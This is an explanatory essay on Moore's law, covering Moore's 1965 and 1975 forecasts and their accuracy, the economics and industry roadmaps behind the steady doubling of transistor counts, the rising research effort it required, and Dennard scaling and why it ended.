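# Moore's law as a single-metric forecast, and whether a similar law can describe what computers and AI systems can do

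## What did Moore predict, and how accurate was he?

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles at a regular interval, about every two years in its best-known form. Gordon Moore published the first version in 1965, while directing research at Fairchild Semiconductor, and co-founded Intel three years later. The doubling continued at an uneven pace for about five decades, taking processors from a few thousand transistors to tens of billions.

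Moore's law concerns the number of components on a chip, which engineers can count, but there is no similar unit for what computers do with those components. Computers forecast weather, translate texts and repair programs, and AI systems now perform thousands of such tasks, some better than others. Whether a similar law could describe these abilities depends partly on why Moore's law worked, and therefore on exactly what Moore predicted.

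### A forecast about cost

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a piece of silicon on which a manufacturer forms many electronic components in one process. These components include transistors, which switch or amplify a current, as well as resistors, capacitors and diodes. In the early 1960s engineers could still buy these parts separately and wire them together, so chips had to compete with separate parts on price. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, therefore treated the number of components on a chip as a question of cost.

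An extra component adds almost nothing to the cost of a simple circuit, because the same piece of silicon in the same package holds it. The cost per component is therefore nearly inversely proportional to the number of components. But each added component is another place where a defect can ruin the chip, so the yield, the share of chips that work, drops. Beyond some number of components, the waste outweighs the saving. A plot of cost per component against the number of components is therefore U-shaped.

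A small model (a simplification, not Moore's own formula) makes the mechanism plain. Let C be the cost of making one chip, n the number of components and Y(n) the yield. The cost per working component is then

c(n) = C / (n × Y(n)).

If the yield of chips with n components falls as e^(−n/k), where k is larger in cleaner factories, the cost per component is lowest at n = k. Halving the defect rate doubles k, so the chip with the lowest cost per component has twice as many components, and each costs half as much. Better manufacturing moves the bottom of the U-shaped cost curve to the right and down, and Moore projected this movement into the future. In his *1995 SPIE Speech* (1995), he recalled that the minimum was at about ten components in 1962. By 1965 it was at 50. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, at a tenth of the 1965 cost per component.

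Moore's forecast for 1975 came from a second graph, which plotted components per chip against the year. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew its line through five points dated 1959 to 1964. The vertical axis was in powers of two, and the points lay close to a straight line that rose one power of two per year, from a single transistor (2^0) in 1959 to roughly 2^6, or 64, by 1965. Moore extended the line by ten years and reached 2^16, or 65,536, which he rounded to 65,000.

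The two graphs do not quite agree. A rise from 10 to 50 components in three years is a doubling every 15 or 16 months, and the line for annual doubling passes through about 2,000 components in 1970, not 1,000. Ilkka Tuomi's *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002) explains that Moore began with the cheapest size of chip and then switched to existing chips, assuming these were the cheapest.

Moore did argue that the figure was feasible. At the spacing factories already achieved, 65,000 components would fit into a quarter of a square inch, and he saw no physical barrier to higher yields, only engineering work. At least one forecaster of the time was bolder. *Moore on Moore*, a history of the law in the newsletter The Chip Letter, describes how Harry Knowles of Westinghouse predicted 250,000 logic gates on a single wafer (the disc of silicon from which manufacturers cut chips) by 1974. Moore,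 who was in the audience, thought the number ridiculous. He later called his own forecast a lucky extrapolation.

### What it takes for something to double

A quantity grows exponentially if it multiplies by the same factor in every equal stretch of time. Savings at 7 percent interest do so: they double in about ten years, then double again in the next ten. The doubling time T sums up the whole path, since

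N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T),

where N₀ is the starting amount and t the time elapsed. Two measurements are enough to recover T. One divides the later amount by the earlier, takes the logarithm to base 2 to get the number of doublings, and divides the elapsed years by that number.

The procedure assumes that "twice as much" is meaningful, which is not true of many numbers. Places in a race form an ordinal scale, which gives only the order. The runner in second place may have lost by a second or by an hour. Temperatures in Celsius form an interval scale. The step from 10 to 20 degrees equals the step from 20 to 30, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because the zero is only the freezing point of water. In Fahrenheit the same two temperatures are 50 and 68, which is not a doubling. Weight forms a ratio scale, which has a true zero, so 20 kilograms is twice 10 kilograms, and the ratio is the same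 in pounds.

A count of components is a ratio scale too. Zero means no components, and a chip with 100 has twice as many as a chip with 50, whether you count them one by one or in dozens. Two people looking at the same chips can settle whether the number doubled in a year, as long as they agree on what to count, a question that caused some trouble in 1975.

### The revision of 1975

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, looked back over sixteen years of chips and found that the number of components per chip had roughly doubled every year. His newest example was a 16,384-bit memory chip, a charge-coupled device. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had made components about 32 times denser. Together these account for a 640-fold increase, whereas sixteen annual doublings make about 65,000. Moore credited the remaining factor of about 100 to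 "device and circuit cleverness", meaning designs that wasted less of the surface on wiring and on the gaps that isolate components.

Since the three factors multiply, their shares have to be reckoned in doublings:

| Cause of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger chips | 20 | 4.3 | 27% |
| Finer lines | 32 | 5.0 | 31% |
| Cleverer design | about 100 | 6.6 | 42% |
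| All three | about 64,000 | 16.0 | 100% |

Later writers have both understated and overstated the share due to cleverness. Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, leaves a little under a third for it, and Tuomi gives it two-thirds.

The split gave Moore a reason to change his forecast. He saw no obstacle to larger chips or finer lines, but the new memory device already packed its components almost as tightly as possible, and he thought cleverness could contribute at most one more factor of four. Larger chips and finer lines alone yield 9.3 doublings in sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore wrote that the pace might fall to about one doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

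Moore predicted the new pace correctly, but growth slowed to it earlier than he expected. Mollick recounts that charge-coupled memories failed commercially because natural background radiation disturbed them. Growth therefore slowed almost at once, and component counts in the late 1970s fell below Moore's projection. By then, they were doubling about every two years.

How good was the original forecast of 65,000? Los Angeles Times' *Better, Cheaper Chips* counts nine doublings in the ten years after 1965, where Moore had expected ten. Tuomi is harsher. No chip with 64,000 components existed in 1975, he argues, and Moore reached his factor of 100 only by reckoning as if one did. Intel did bring out a 16-kilobit memory chip that year with somewhat over 16,384 transistors and about as many capacitors, roughly 33,000 components in all, or 2^15. That agrees with nine doublings, and it would cut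 the factor for cleverness to about 50. (Engineers have since dropped the capacitors and count transistors alone, which by itself halves the figure for such a chip.)

Moore's forecast was one doubling short after ten years, which is still very good for a forecast based on five points. But that result is for the most complex chips on sale, while his original article was about the chips that were cheapest per component. He had quietly switched measures by 1975. He also left chips from between 1965 and 1968 off his 1975 graph, and explained in 1979 that hardly any of them came near the limit of what factories could make. Mollick notes that the line would look much less regular with those chips included. Ordinary processors were far below the line. For example, Intel's 8080, the processor used in the first personal computers, had 4,500 transistors.

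### Twelve, eighteen or twenty-four months

Two processors are enough for a rough check. Intel's 4004 of 1971 had 2,250 transistors, and its Pentium 4 of 2000 had 42 million. That is about 18,700 times as many, or 14.2 doublings in 29 years, which is one every 2.04 years. The rate is almost the same with a newer chip. Apple says its M1 Max of 2021 has 57 billion transistors, which is 24.6 doublings in the 50 years since the 4004, or one every 2.03 years.

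The same starting point shows how much depends on the interval one writes into the law:

| Assumed doubling time | Predicted transistors in 2000 | Compared with the Pentium 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.2 trillion | about 29,000 times too many |
| 18 months | 1.5 billion | 35 times too many |
| 24 months | 52 million | 1.2 times too many |

The middle row is the version most people quote, but Moore never proposed it. He attributed it to his Intel colleague Dave House, who reasoned that if the number of transistors doubled every two years while each transistor also became faster, computer performance would double every 18 months. Tuomi found the 18-month figure applied to transistor counts in the industry's roadmap for 2001, in an IBM press release and in papers by economists.

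Tuomi's main objection is that, over the decades, people changed both the law's doubling interval and what was supposed to double: components on the cheapest chip, components on the most complex chip, the speed of processors, or the computing power that a fixed sum buys. With so many versions, somebody could always find one that fitted the latest data. Tuomi concluded that the law "never was valid". Friedman and Hanbicki (2021) likewise argue in *Prolegomena To Any Future Device Physics* that a statement people can bend to fit any outcome cannot be tested, so it is not a hypothesis.

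Tuomi backed the charge with data on each version. For speed, he used the ratings of Intel's processors in millions of instructions per second, which rose about tenfold in the first ten years. That means they doubled in a little over three years, not 18 months. This evidence is solid, though Tuomi himself cautions that instructions per second are a poor gauge of what a processor achieves, because one instruction can do more or less work than another.

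Arithmetic errors weaken Tuomi's case on price. By about 1990, economists who corrected computer prices for improvements in quality had found declines of 20 to 30 percent a year. Tuomi converts these into halving times of 45 and 32 months, but the correct figures are 37 and 23. The error matters most for the late 1990s, when one estimate has the quality-adjusted price of desktop computers falling 41 percent a year. Tuomi gives a halving time of 24 months for that decline, but the correct figure is about 16, which is faster than the popular rule. Another estimate for nearly the same years gives a decline of only 17 percent a year, or a halving time of about 45 months. Whether prices fit the rule therefore depends on how they are corrected for quality, and Tuomi is still right that nobody knew how to measure what was supposed to halve.

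His verdict is too severe for the transistor count itself. By his own arithmetic, the 18-month rule overestimates the Pentium 4's transistor count by about 1.4 billion, and the two-year rule overestimates it by about 10 million. The evidence supports a narrow version of the law, that from the mid-1970s the number of transistors on the most complex chips on sale doubled about every two years, averaged over a decade or more. Moore predicted that pace in advance and gave a reason for it, and the prediction could have proved wrong. Friedman and Hanbicki's objection applies to the loose family of laws, but not to this version. Some of the credit was still assigned in hindsight. Moore knew what Intel's engineers had in development, and his loose wording in 1975 let later writers settle on whichever interval fit the data. Mollick fitted a trend to 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s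 and found that the number of transistors per square millimetre doubled about every 26 months.

The doubling time is an average, and a smooth exponential that describes the half-century fairly well is a poor description of any particular five years. Among Intel's processors, Tuomi found a doubling time of about 22 months in the first decade, 33 months after the 80386 and 54 months across the early Pentium families. Transistor counts then rose sharply as Intel moved memory onto the processor chip. One Celeron model had 7.5 million transistors in June 1998, and the version released a couple of months later had 19 million, with memory accounting for nearly all of the difference. The result of a check with two end points, like the one above, can therefore shift noticeably with the choice of chip. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) describes the density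 of Intel's chips between 1959 and 2013 as six waves. In each wave, density rose at least tenfold within about six years and then hardly changed for three or more.

### Density and cost in 2025 and 2026

The number of transistors on a chip can also rise because chips get bigger. The Chip Letter notes that the M1 Max measures 425 square millimetres, while the Intel 8080 measured 20. Some recent products join several pieces of silicon in one package and are still counted as one chip. In *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!*, Zhang (2022) therefore prefers density, the number of transistors per unit of area, and estimates that it takes more than three years to double. Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief executive, had long insisted that the law was alive, but around the end of 2023 he too conceded that the pace was "closer to every 3 years".

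The trend in cost has changed more than the trend in density. Intel's *Press Kit* defines the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost", and in Moore's article the falling cost per component was the reason to build bigger circuits. That fall seems to have stopped around 2012. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chips aren't getting cheaper to make*, Milind Shah of Google found that the cost per transistor has stayed flat since the 28-nanometre generation, which entered mass production in 2012. Manufacturers name each generation of their process after a length, although the names no longer match the size of any part.

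The cost per transistor appears to be rising with the 2-nanometre generation. Fudzilla's *TSMC hikes wafer prices and kills cheap transistors* (2025) reports that TSMC, the dominant contract chipmaker, charges about $20,000 for a 3-nanometre wafer and more than $30,000 for a 2-nanometre one. The blog Live in the Future estimates that density rose only about 23 percent between the two. On these figures, a wafer costs 1.5 times as much and holds 1.23 times as many transistors, so each transistor costs about 22 percent more. Sims, in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%*, cites a Taiwanese newspaper's figure of 66 percent for the wafer price increase, which would make each transistor about 35 percent more expensive.

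These are press reports and outside estimates, so the exact percentages deserve little trust, but the claim that the cost per transistor is rising is better supported. TechInsights' *Moore's Law broken?* reaches it from general inflation alone. At 4 percent a year, prices rise 8.2 percent in two years, so a density gain of 7 percent over the same period cannot keep the cost per transistor from rising. If the blog's estimate of density is anywhere near right, the step from 3 to 2 nanometres, which it dates to 2022 and 2025, was slow enough that density would take about ten years to double, far longer than Gelsinger's three.

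Moore's 1965 forecast assumed that the chip with the lowest cost per component would hold more components every year, and buyers of the newest chips can no longer count on that. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age*, an analyst firm's study of TSMC's newest processes, finds that the value of the work customers run on each new generation increasingly has to justify its price.

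## Why did the doubling continue for so long?

The doubling continued because engineers could keep making the same improvement, and because each round earned enough money to pay for the next. The regular timing of the rounds is harder to explain. Competition between chipmakers and an industry-wide timetable account for some of it, but companies had to put ever more effort into research to keep up the pace.

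### Room to shrink

Chipmakers use light to print transistors on silicon as flat patterns. If they shrink every length in the pattern to about 0.7 of its former size, each transistor takes up about half its former area (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), so twice as many fit on the chip. They can repeat this with the smaller pattern, and ten rounds multiply the number of transistors per unit of area by about a thousand while shrinking lengths only to about a thirtieth of the original. Smaller transistors also switched faster without heating the chip more, as long as a rule called Dennard scaling held.

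The industry's plans followed this recipe closely. Spencer and Seidel's *International Technology Roadmaps* lists the line widths that American chipmakers planned in 1994: 0.35 micrometres for 1995, then 0.25, 0.18, 0.13, 0.10 and 0.07 at three-year intervals. Each width is 0.70 to 0.77 times the one before. The last was planned for 2010, sixteen years ahead, and Spencer and Seidel, who worked for the chipmakers' research consortium SEMATECH, saw no fundamental limit that would prevent good transistors of that size.

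Few technologies have as much room to improve as the transistor did. The computer scientists Peter Denning and Ted Lewis point out that six doublings in the fuel economy of the best cars would mean 1,600 miles per gallon, and no known design could achieve that. A car has to move people, who stay the same size, whereas a transistor only has to switch a current, which takes far less material than the transistors of 1965 contained.

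Even so, the work was not routine. In the late 1970s, according to Mollick, the industry expected its usual method of printing circuits with light to fail by the mid-1980s, and some companies developed expensive alternatives. Improvements to the old method kept it in use for decades. Physics allowed smaller transistors, but making them could require a new material, as Moore (2006) describes in *Moore's Law at 40*. In the 90-nanometre generation, the insulating layer inside each transistor was 1.2 nanometres thick, only a couple of molecules, and current leaked through it. Intel was testing another insulator that worked in a layer of 3 nanometres and cut the leakage more than a hundredfold.

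### How each generation paid for the next

Moore noticed that chipmakers had always sold silicon at about the same price per unit area, roughly a billion dollars an acre, or 25 cents per square millimetre. If that price stays constant while density doubles, the price of a transistor halves, so the industry's income grows only if customers buy more than twice as many transistors.

Spencer and Seidel estimate that, over several decades, the cost of a component fell by about 30 percent a year while the industry's sales grew by more than 15 percent a year. If prices fell as fast as costs, the number of components sold must have grown by about 64 percent a year (1.15 / 0.70 = 1.64). During part of the 1970s, Moore recalls, factories made more transistors in a year than in all previous years combined.

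Experts had not foreseen so much demand. In 1964, Patrick Haggerty of Texas Instruments predicted at an industry panel that the industry would be making 750 million logic gates a year in about a decade. Moore thought this perceptive at the time but later called it a ridiculously large underestimate. Much of the demand came from products that did not exist in 1965, especially memory chips and microprocessors. By about 2005, the industry was shipping more than 10^18 transistors a year, at an average price of a ten-millionth of a dollar each.

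The doubling was vulnerable to the rising cost of factories. Denning and Lewis cite Rock's law, a companion to Moore's law, under which the cost of a new chip factory doubles about every four years. That is 19 percent growth a year, while sales growing at 15 percent a year take five years to double. Moore also complained in 2006 that equipment costs were still rising exponentially while the industry was growing more slowly than before, and that companies had to keep upgrading anyway. A company with older technology needs more silicon for the same circuit, so its chips cost more, and they are also slower.

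This cycle of falling prices and rising sales explains why companies kept investing, but not why the doubling took two years. Doubling every three years would also have made transistors cheaper and opened new markets, though more slowly.

### Did the law fulfil itself?

A popular explanation for the doubling interval is that the industry adopted Moore's forecast as its goal. The Computer History Museum's *Moore's Law@50* describes the forecast as a self-fulfilling prophecy that guided executives worldwide. If that is right, companies should have started aiming for the forecast before the trend was established.

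The early decades do not fit the idea that the forecast itself kept the doubling going. Moore told Mollick that he doubted anybody was planning a business around his 1975 forecast, and the phrase "Moore's law" dates only from about that time. In 2006 he wrote that the industry did not analyse its pace at first, and only later recognised a pattern and deliberately tried to continue it. Lécuyer (2022), in *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, argues instead that Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation, selling chips and beating competitors, and that Moore and his associates promoted it because Intel depended on other companies for materials and machines. Both accounts can be true if the law guided Moore's own companies before it guided the rest of the industry. But a forecast published in 1965 cannot have caused the annual doubling that Moore had observed since 1959.

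Around 1980, competition could keep chipmakers on pace without an agreed target. Mollick's main example is the 64-kilobit memory chip. Until the late 1970s the industry was almost entirely American, and relatively few companies made each kind of chip, so delays at those companies held up the whole generation. From 1976 to 1979, Japan's government and five of its electronics companies ran a joint research programme that brought the Japanese companies level with the American ones. American companies tried to build techniques for the following generation, the 256-kilobit chip, into their 64-kilobit designs, and ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their 16-kilobit designs instead and reached the market almost two years earlier. By 1983 they had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

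The cost of a memory chip fell quickly as production grew, so the first companies to sell a new generation could undercut the rest. A company could therefore lose by moving too slowly or by attempting too much at once. This is a good explanation for a regular pace, but it rests largely on one episode and on Mollick's judgement that the American delays would otherwise have held up the whole generation.

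### The roadmaps

The industry later coordinated formally through technology roadmaps, which list what each part of the chipmaking process has to achieve and by when. Chipmakers buy their machines and materials from many specialised companies, and a new generation of chips can start only when all the essential machines and materials are ready. Without a shared schedule, a toolmaker could finish two years early and have no buyers, or finish two years late and delay everyone else.

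SEMATECH's future members held their first planning workshops in 1987 and 1988. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association, whose technology committee Moore chaired, gathered about 200 people from companies, universities and government to plan five generations of chip technology, up to 2007. Eleven working groups dealt with areas such as lithography (the printing of patterns), wiring and packaging. They also set a target for the cost of processing each square centimetre of silicon and divided it among the steps, with 35 percent for lithography. SEMATECH later used the resulting roadmap as its strategic plan, and the US government used it to help decide which research to fund.

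For the 1994 edition, the roadmap's organisers assumed that Moore's law would hold and that complexity would grow fourfold every three years, or double every 18 months. According to Spencer and Seidel, many experts challenged this assumption, but the participants could not agree on how to model a slowdown, so they did not plan for one.

The 1992 edition started with a target, which was for memory chips to go from 16 megabits in 1992 to 16 gigabits in 2007, about a thousandfold increase. Over the same years, line widths were to shrink from 0.5 to 0.10 micrometres, making components 25 times denser, and the chips were to become 7.6 times larger. Together, these changes would increase capacity 190-fold. Engineers had to find the remaining factor of more than five elsewhere, such as in more compact memory cells.

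But the industry did not simply follow the roadmaps. In April 1991, nearly 100 specialists met in North Carolina to discuss a plan called MicroTech 2000, which would have brought 0.12-micrometre technology to production by 2000, about one generation ahead of existing forecasts. Many in the industry thought this technically possible but doubted that it would pay. The 1994 roadmap scheduled the nearest equivalent, 0.13 micrometres, for 2004.

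Chipmakers then beat the 1994 schedule. Moore writes that once they recognised that a new generation came every three years, they moved to two-year generations to get ahead of their competitors. The roadmap had planned 100 nanometres for 2007, but the 90-nanometre generation was entering production by about 2005. Moore considers this a strong example of how awareness of the trend drove the industry, and it is. But a purely self-fulfilling prophecy would have kept the generations three years apart. The interval shortened because companies knew what their competitors were aiming at and tried to do better.

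The change also shows that the same doubling time can have different causes. When finer lines double the density every three years, doubling the number of transistors per chip every two years also requires chips to grow by about 12 percent a year in area or use their area better. With a new generation every two years, finer lines alone are enough.

The evidence therefore supports a modest version of the self-fulfilling account. From the 1990s, and perhaps earlier inside Intel, Moore's law helped companies decide when to have the next generation ready, but it did not start the trend or set the pace by itself. Schaller's study of the roadmap's history, *Technological innovation in the semiconductor industry* (2001), likewise treats Moore's law as one part of a broader arrangement that also depended on technology, economics, institutions and culture.

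### Eighteen times the effort

Meeting the dates became more and more expensive. The economists Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured by how much. They begin with a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

For Moore's law, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses a constant growth rate of 35 percent a year, which under continuous compounding is a doubling every two years. It estimates the "effective" number of researchers by adding up the research spending of 30 chip companies and 11 makers of chip equipment, then dividing the total by the average income of American men with a college degree. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. This number also reflects spending on equipment and materials, and it gives less weight to less talented researchers, who earn less.

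The research effort behind the doubling rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since the rate of doubling stayed the same, research productivity must have fallen by the same factor, or about 6.8 percent a year. At 2014 productivity, a research effort the size of 1971's would have needed about 36 years for one doubling.

The exact factor depends on which research spending is counted. Intel, for instance, did more and more research that had little to do with packing transistors onto chips, and semiconductors fell from 75 percent of its patents in 1970 to 8 percent in 2010. When Bloom and colleagues weight each company's spending by the semiconductor share of its patents, the factor drops to 8. A broader measure gives 26. Intel's spending alone gives 347, but that mostly reflects the growth of a young company that had 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending in 1971.

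More seriously, the data may miss companies from the early 1970s that have since disappeared, which would make the increase look too large. The economists tried to limit this by including companies such as Fairchild. Their assumption of constant growth matters less, because any slowdown in Moore's law would mean that productivity fell even further. It is safe to say the effort grew several-fold, but the figure of 18 is only approximate.

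Bloom and colleagues' finding that progress got "harder" depends on measuring it in percentages, so that going from 2,000 transistors to 4,000 counts as much as going from 20 billion to 40 billion. Measured by the number of transistors added to a chip, researchers became far more productive, because doubling every two years increased the number on a chip about three-million-fold over the same 43 years. Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that their title might more accurately have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve.

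The doubling stayed steady for four decades because research effort rose nearly enough to offset falling research productivity. The identity that relates the two to growth does not require them to balance. One plausible reason they did is that chipmakers treated the date of the next generation as fixed and spent whatever it took to meet it. At least once companies were planning around Moore's law, the pace of progress set the research budget, the reverse of what happens in many industries.

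This could last only while sales grew fast enough to pay for it. The Soft Machines blog post *Eroom's law strikes again* argues that the rising burden of research must be a large part of why growth in computing power has slowed. That seems likely, but the physical obstacles that made research more expensive would also have slowed progress directly, and the spending data cannot separate the two effects.

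### Growth at three levels

Denning and Lewis find a self-fulfilling prophecy too weak an explanation, since companies in other industries would also like to double their products' performance every two years. They argue that computing grew exponentially at three levels at once (chips, whole computer systems and the community of users) and that a bottleneck at any level would have held back the others.

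A processor has the advantage of being made of a huge number of simple, nearly identical parts. Engineers who learn to halve the size of one part can do the same to all of them. They can then fit twice as many on a chip, and twice as many parts can carry out twice as many steps of a computation.

However, a faster chip is of little use in a computer whose memory or cooling cannot keep up, so engineers had to remove one bottleneck after another. Software can also be a bottleneck. If a tenth of a program's work has to run one step at a time, the program can never run more than ten times faster, no matter how many processors share the rest. Programmers partly escaped this limit by using additional processors to handle more data, for example by having each one search a different part of a large collection.

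For users, Denning and Lewis borrow a model of how innovations spread. Let n be the number of people who use a technology, N the number who might ever use it, and a the rate at which each user wins over others at the start. Then

dn/dt = a × n × (1 − n/N).

While n is small, the last factor is close to 1 and the number of users grows exponentially, doubling every 0.69/a years. When half of all potential users have adopted the technology, the growth rate has fallen by half, and it then declines towards zero, so the curve is S-shaped. A technology's performance often follows a similar curve, as engineers use up the improvements its design allows.

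Growth can therefore continue only if companies switch to a new technology before the old one levels off. When heat stopped chipmakers from running a single processor faster, they put several processors on each chip. Denning and Lewis also cite a graph by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, in which the speed of computation rises through five successive technologies during the twentieth century.

This explains well how a trend can outlast the technologies behind it. It also includes a point that the economics of the chip industry leaves out, that chips were worth buying only if the rest of the computer and its users kept up. But it does not explain a constant rate, because a new technology can arrive late or improve more slowly than the old one did. Denning and Lewis say that Kurzweil's graph rises by 14 powers of ten in 100 years and describe this as a doubling every 1.3 years, but it is actually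 a doubling about every 2.2 years. The fastest computers did double roughly every 1.3 years between 1965 and 2015, gaining 12 powers of ten. The two graphs cover different machines, but they give no reason to think that growth stayed at one rate as technologies changed.

### Why was the rate so steady?

In Scientific American's *Moore's Law Keeps Going, Defying Expectations*, Denning suggested that the law might be self-fulfilling, but called it a mystery why the result was a constant doubling rather than some other rate or a series of spikes. In the same article, the computer scientist Calvin Lin said that if the industry could have gone faster, somebody would have.

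The doubling is puzzling partly because it looks steadier over the long run than it was over shorter periods, when the pace varied widely. Even for memory chips, the most regular product, Mollick's fitted curve accounts for only 76 percent of the variation in density. But the pace kept returning to a doubling about every two years, and that still needs an explanation.

Lin's remark covers the risk of moving too fast. The American memory makers who attempted too much at once lost their market, and the backers of MicroTech 2000 could not convince the industry that a faster schedule would pay. But a company that fell behind had higher costs and worse products. These pressures kept companies close to one another, but they would have done so at other speeds too, and the speed did change when the industry moved from three-year to two-year generations.

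The number of suppliers may also have helped. As a rough illustration, suppose a new generation needs ten new machines from ten companies, and each company independently takes anywhere from two to four years. A single company takes three years on average, with a standard deviation of seven months. The last of the ten finishes after 3.8 years on average, with a standard deviation of only two months. Waiting for one another makes the industry slower but more regular. A shared deadline can recover some of the lost time, because everybody can see early which machine will be late and put more people on it.

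None of this lets us derive the two-year interval from first principles. The interval seems to have depended on how long it took to develop new tools and how quickly customers would pay for them, and both might have been different. It is best to treat the interval as an observed fact about one industry.

### A target without the room

The industry's history suggests that a shared target could not have produced the trend if transistors had been as hard to shrink as cars. In 1975, when Moore predicted a few more years of annual doubling, Intel had a 32-kilobit charge-coupled memory nearly ready for production, with 64-kilobit and 256-kilobit versions to follow. Intel had the designs and was confident in its plan, but the memories' sensitivity to radiation ended the annual doubling.

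Moore also predicted in 1975 that wafers would keep growing at the same rate. A colleague at Intel calculated that this would mean 57-inch wafers by 2000. In 2005, the industry was using wafers of about 12 inches. This is a weaker test because nobody had made 57 inches a target, but it shows that past exponential growth guarantees little about future growth, even in the industry that produced Moore's law.

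The roadmaps provide the best evidence. By 2009 the American plan had become an international one. The *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS, 2009) lists the industry associations of Europe, Japan, Korea, Taiwan and the United States as joint sponsors. Coordination was broader than ever and the goal was well known, yet the cost per transistor stopped falling around three years later.

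## Why could one count stand for computing as a whole, and when did it stop?

Transistor count could stand for computing as a whole until about 2004 because the things computer buyers wanted improved along with it. Smaller transistors were faster and used less power, and ordinary processors used both gains to run existing programs faster. After that, chips kept gaining transistors but their clock speeds stalled, and the value of the extra transistors came to depend on what the user wanted to compute.

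### Smaller, faster and no hotter

In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor by a factor k and lower its voltage by the same factor. The electric field inside the transistor is voltage divided by distance, so it stays the same, and the transistor works as before.

1. Each transistor takes up 1/k² of its former area, so k² times as many fit on the same piece of silicon.
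2. To switch, a transistor has to charge its gate, the electrode that controls the current. The gate's capacitance C, meaning the charge it holds per volt, is proportional to its area divided by the thickness of the insulator beneath it. The area shrinks by k² and the thickness by k, so C shrinks by k.
3. The current I also shrinks by k. It depends on the ratio of the transistor's width to its length, which does not change, on the capacitance per unit of area, which grows by k, and on the square of the voltage, which shrinks by k².
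4. The switching delay is roughly C × V / I, the charge needed divided by the current that delivers it. Since all three quantities shrink by k, so does the delay, and the clock that paces the processor can run k times as fast.
5. Power is frequency × C × V², the formula that Hennessy (2020) gives in his slides on the future of processors. Frequency grows by k, C shrinks by k and V² shrinks by k², so each transistor uses 1/k² of the power it used before.
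6. There are k² times as many transistors per unit of area, each using 1/k² of the power. Power per unit of area does not change.

A typical generation of chips had k of about 1.4:

| Quantity | Change | For k = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Lengths and voltage | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Transistors per unit of area | k² | 1.96 |
| Switching delay | 1/k | 0.71 |
| Clock speed | k | 1.4 |
| Power per transistor | 1/k² | 0.51 |
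| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

A square millimetre of the new chip can therefore perform 1.96 × 1.4 = 2.7 times as many switching operations per second without getting hotter.

Buyers could see the result in the speed and memory of their computers. *Introduction & Matrix Multiplication*, an MIT lecture (Leiserson, 2018), compares Apple computers that sold for similar prices. The Apple II of 1977 ran at 1 megahertz and had 48 kilobytes of memory, and the Power Macintosh G5 of 2004 ran at 1.8 gigahertz and had 256 megabytes. Over those 27 years, clock speed doubled every 2.5 years and memory every 2.2, not far from the two years of Moore's law.

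Dennard scaling accounts for only part of this. Shrinking transistors by a factor of 1.4 every two or three years speeds up the clock by 12 to 18 percent a year, but Apple's clock speeds rose by about 32 percent a year. Engineers got some of the difference by splitting the work on each instruction into shorter steps, which uses more power. According to the National Academies' *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), the power a chip consumed also rose exponentially for years. So real chips did get hotter, though far less than they would have without falling voltages.

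### How old programs got faster

The time a program takes is the product of three terms:

running time = instructions in the program × clock cycles per instruction × time per cycle.

Faster transistors reduce the third term. Extra transistors reduce the second, because designers can use them for a cache (a small, fast memory close to the processor) and for circuits that work on several instructions at once. The first term depends on the program, which doesn't need to change as long as the new processor accepts the same instructions as the old one. By contrast, the ENIAC of 1946 could in theory compute anything, but its operators had to rewire it by hand for a new kind of calculation.

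Pollack's rule is a rule of thumb that a processor's performance grows with the square root of its transistor count. Doubling the transistors then gives about 1.4 times the performance at the same clock speed. If the clock also runs 1.4 times as fast, performance roughly doubles. This is the closest thing to an explanation of why doubling the count should have doubled the speed, and it is partly luck that the two factors multiply to 2.

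Computing speed never matched the transistor count exactly. Hennessy and Patterson's textbook reports that processor performance on the SPEC benchmarks, a standard set of programs, grew about 25 percent a year before the mid-1980s and about 52 percent a year from then until 2003. At those rates, performance doubled every 3.1 years and then every 20 months. (The first rate agrees well with Tuomi's figure for Intel's early processors.) Performance therefore grew more slowly than the transistor count in the first period and faster in the second, when designers had better ideas about how to use the transistors. Someone who used Moore's law in 1980 to predict computing speed would have correctly expected it to rise, but at the wrong rate.

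For decades, almost every user gained from the same improvement in performance. Leiserson calls performance the "currency of computing" because programmers can trade it for other things, such as code that is easier to write, test and change. The computer scientist Michael Jackson's first rule of program optimisation was "Don't do it". This was sensible advice when next year's processor would run the same code faster anyway.

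### Why the voltage stopped falling

Dennard's recipe requires the voltage to fall with every generation, but leakage prevents this. A transistor turns on when the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. Below the threshold it should carry no current, but a little leaks through because some electrons have enough heat energy to get across. The leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls, roughly tenfold or more for every tenth of a volt. That rate depends on temperature, which does not shrink with the transistor.

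Engineers could not lower the supply voltage while keeping the threshold fixed, because a transistor switches slowly when its supply is barely above its threshold. The recipe also required ever thinner insulators, which had begun to leak too. By the mid-2000s, supply voltages had settled at around one volt.

Repeating step 5 with a constant voltage shows how much this mattered. If the clock still speeds up by k, each transistor uses as much power as before, but there are k² times as many, so power per unit of area doubles each generation. After five generations it would be about thirty times higher. Even if the clock speed stays fixed, power per unit of area rises by a factor of k, or 40 percent per generation, unless part of the chip, known as "dark silicon", is switched off at any given time.

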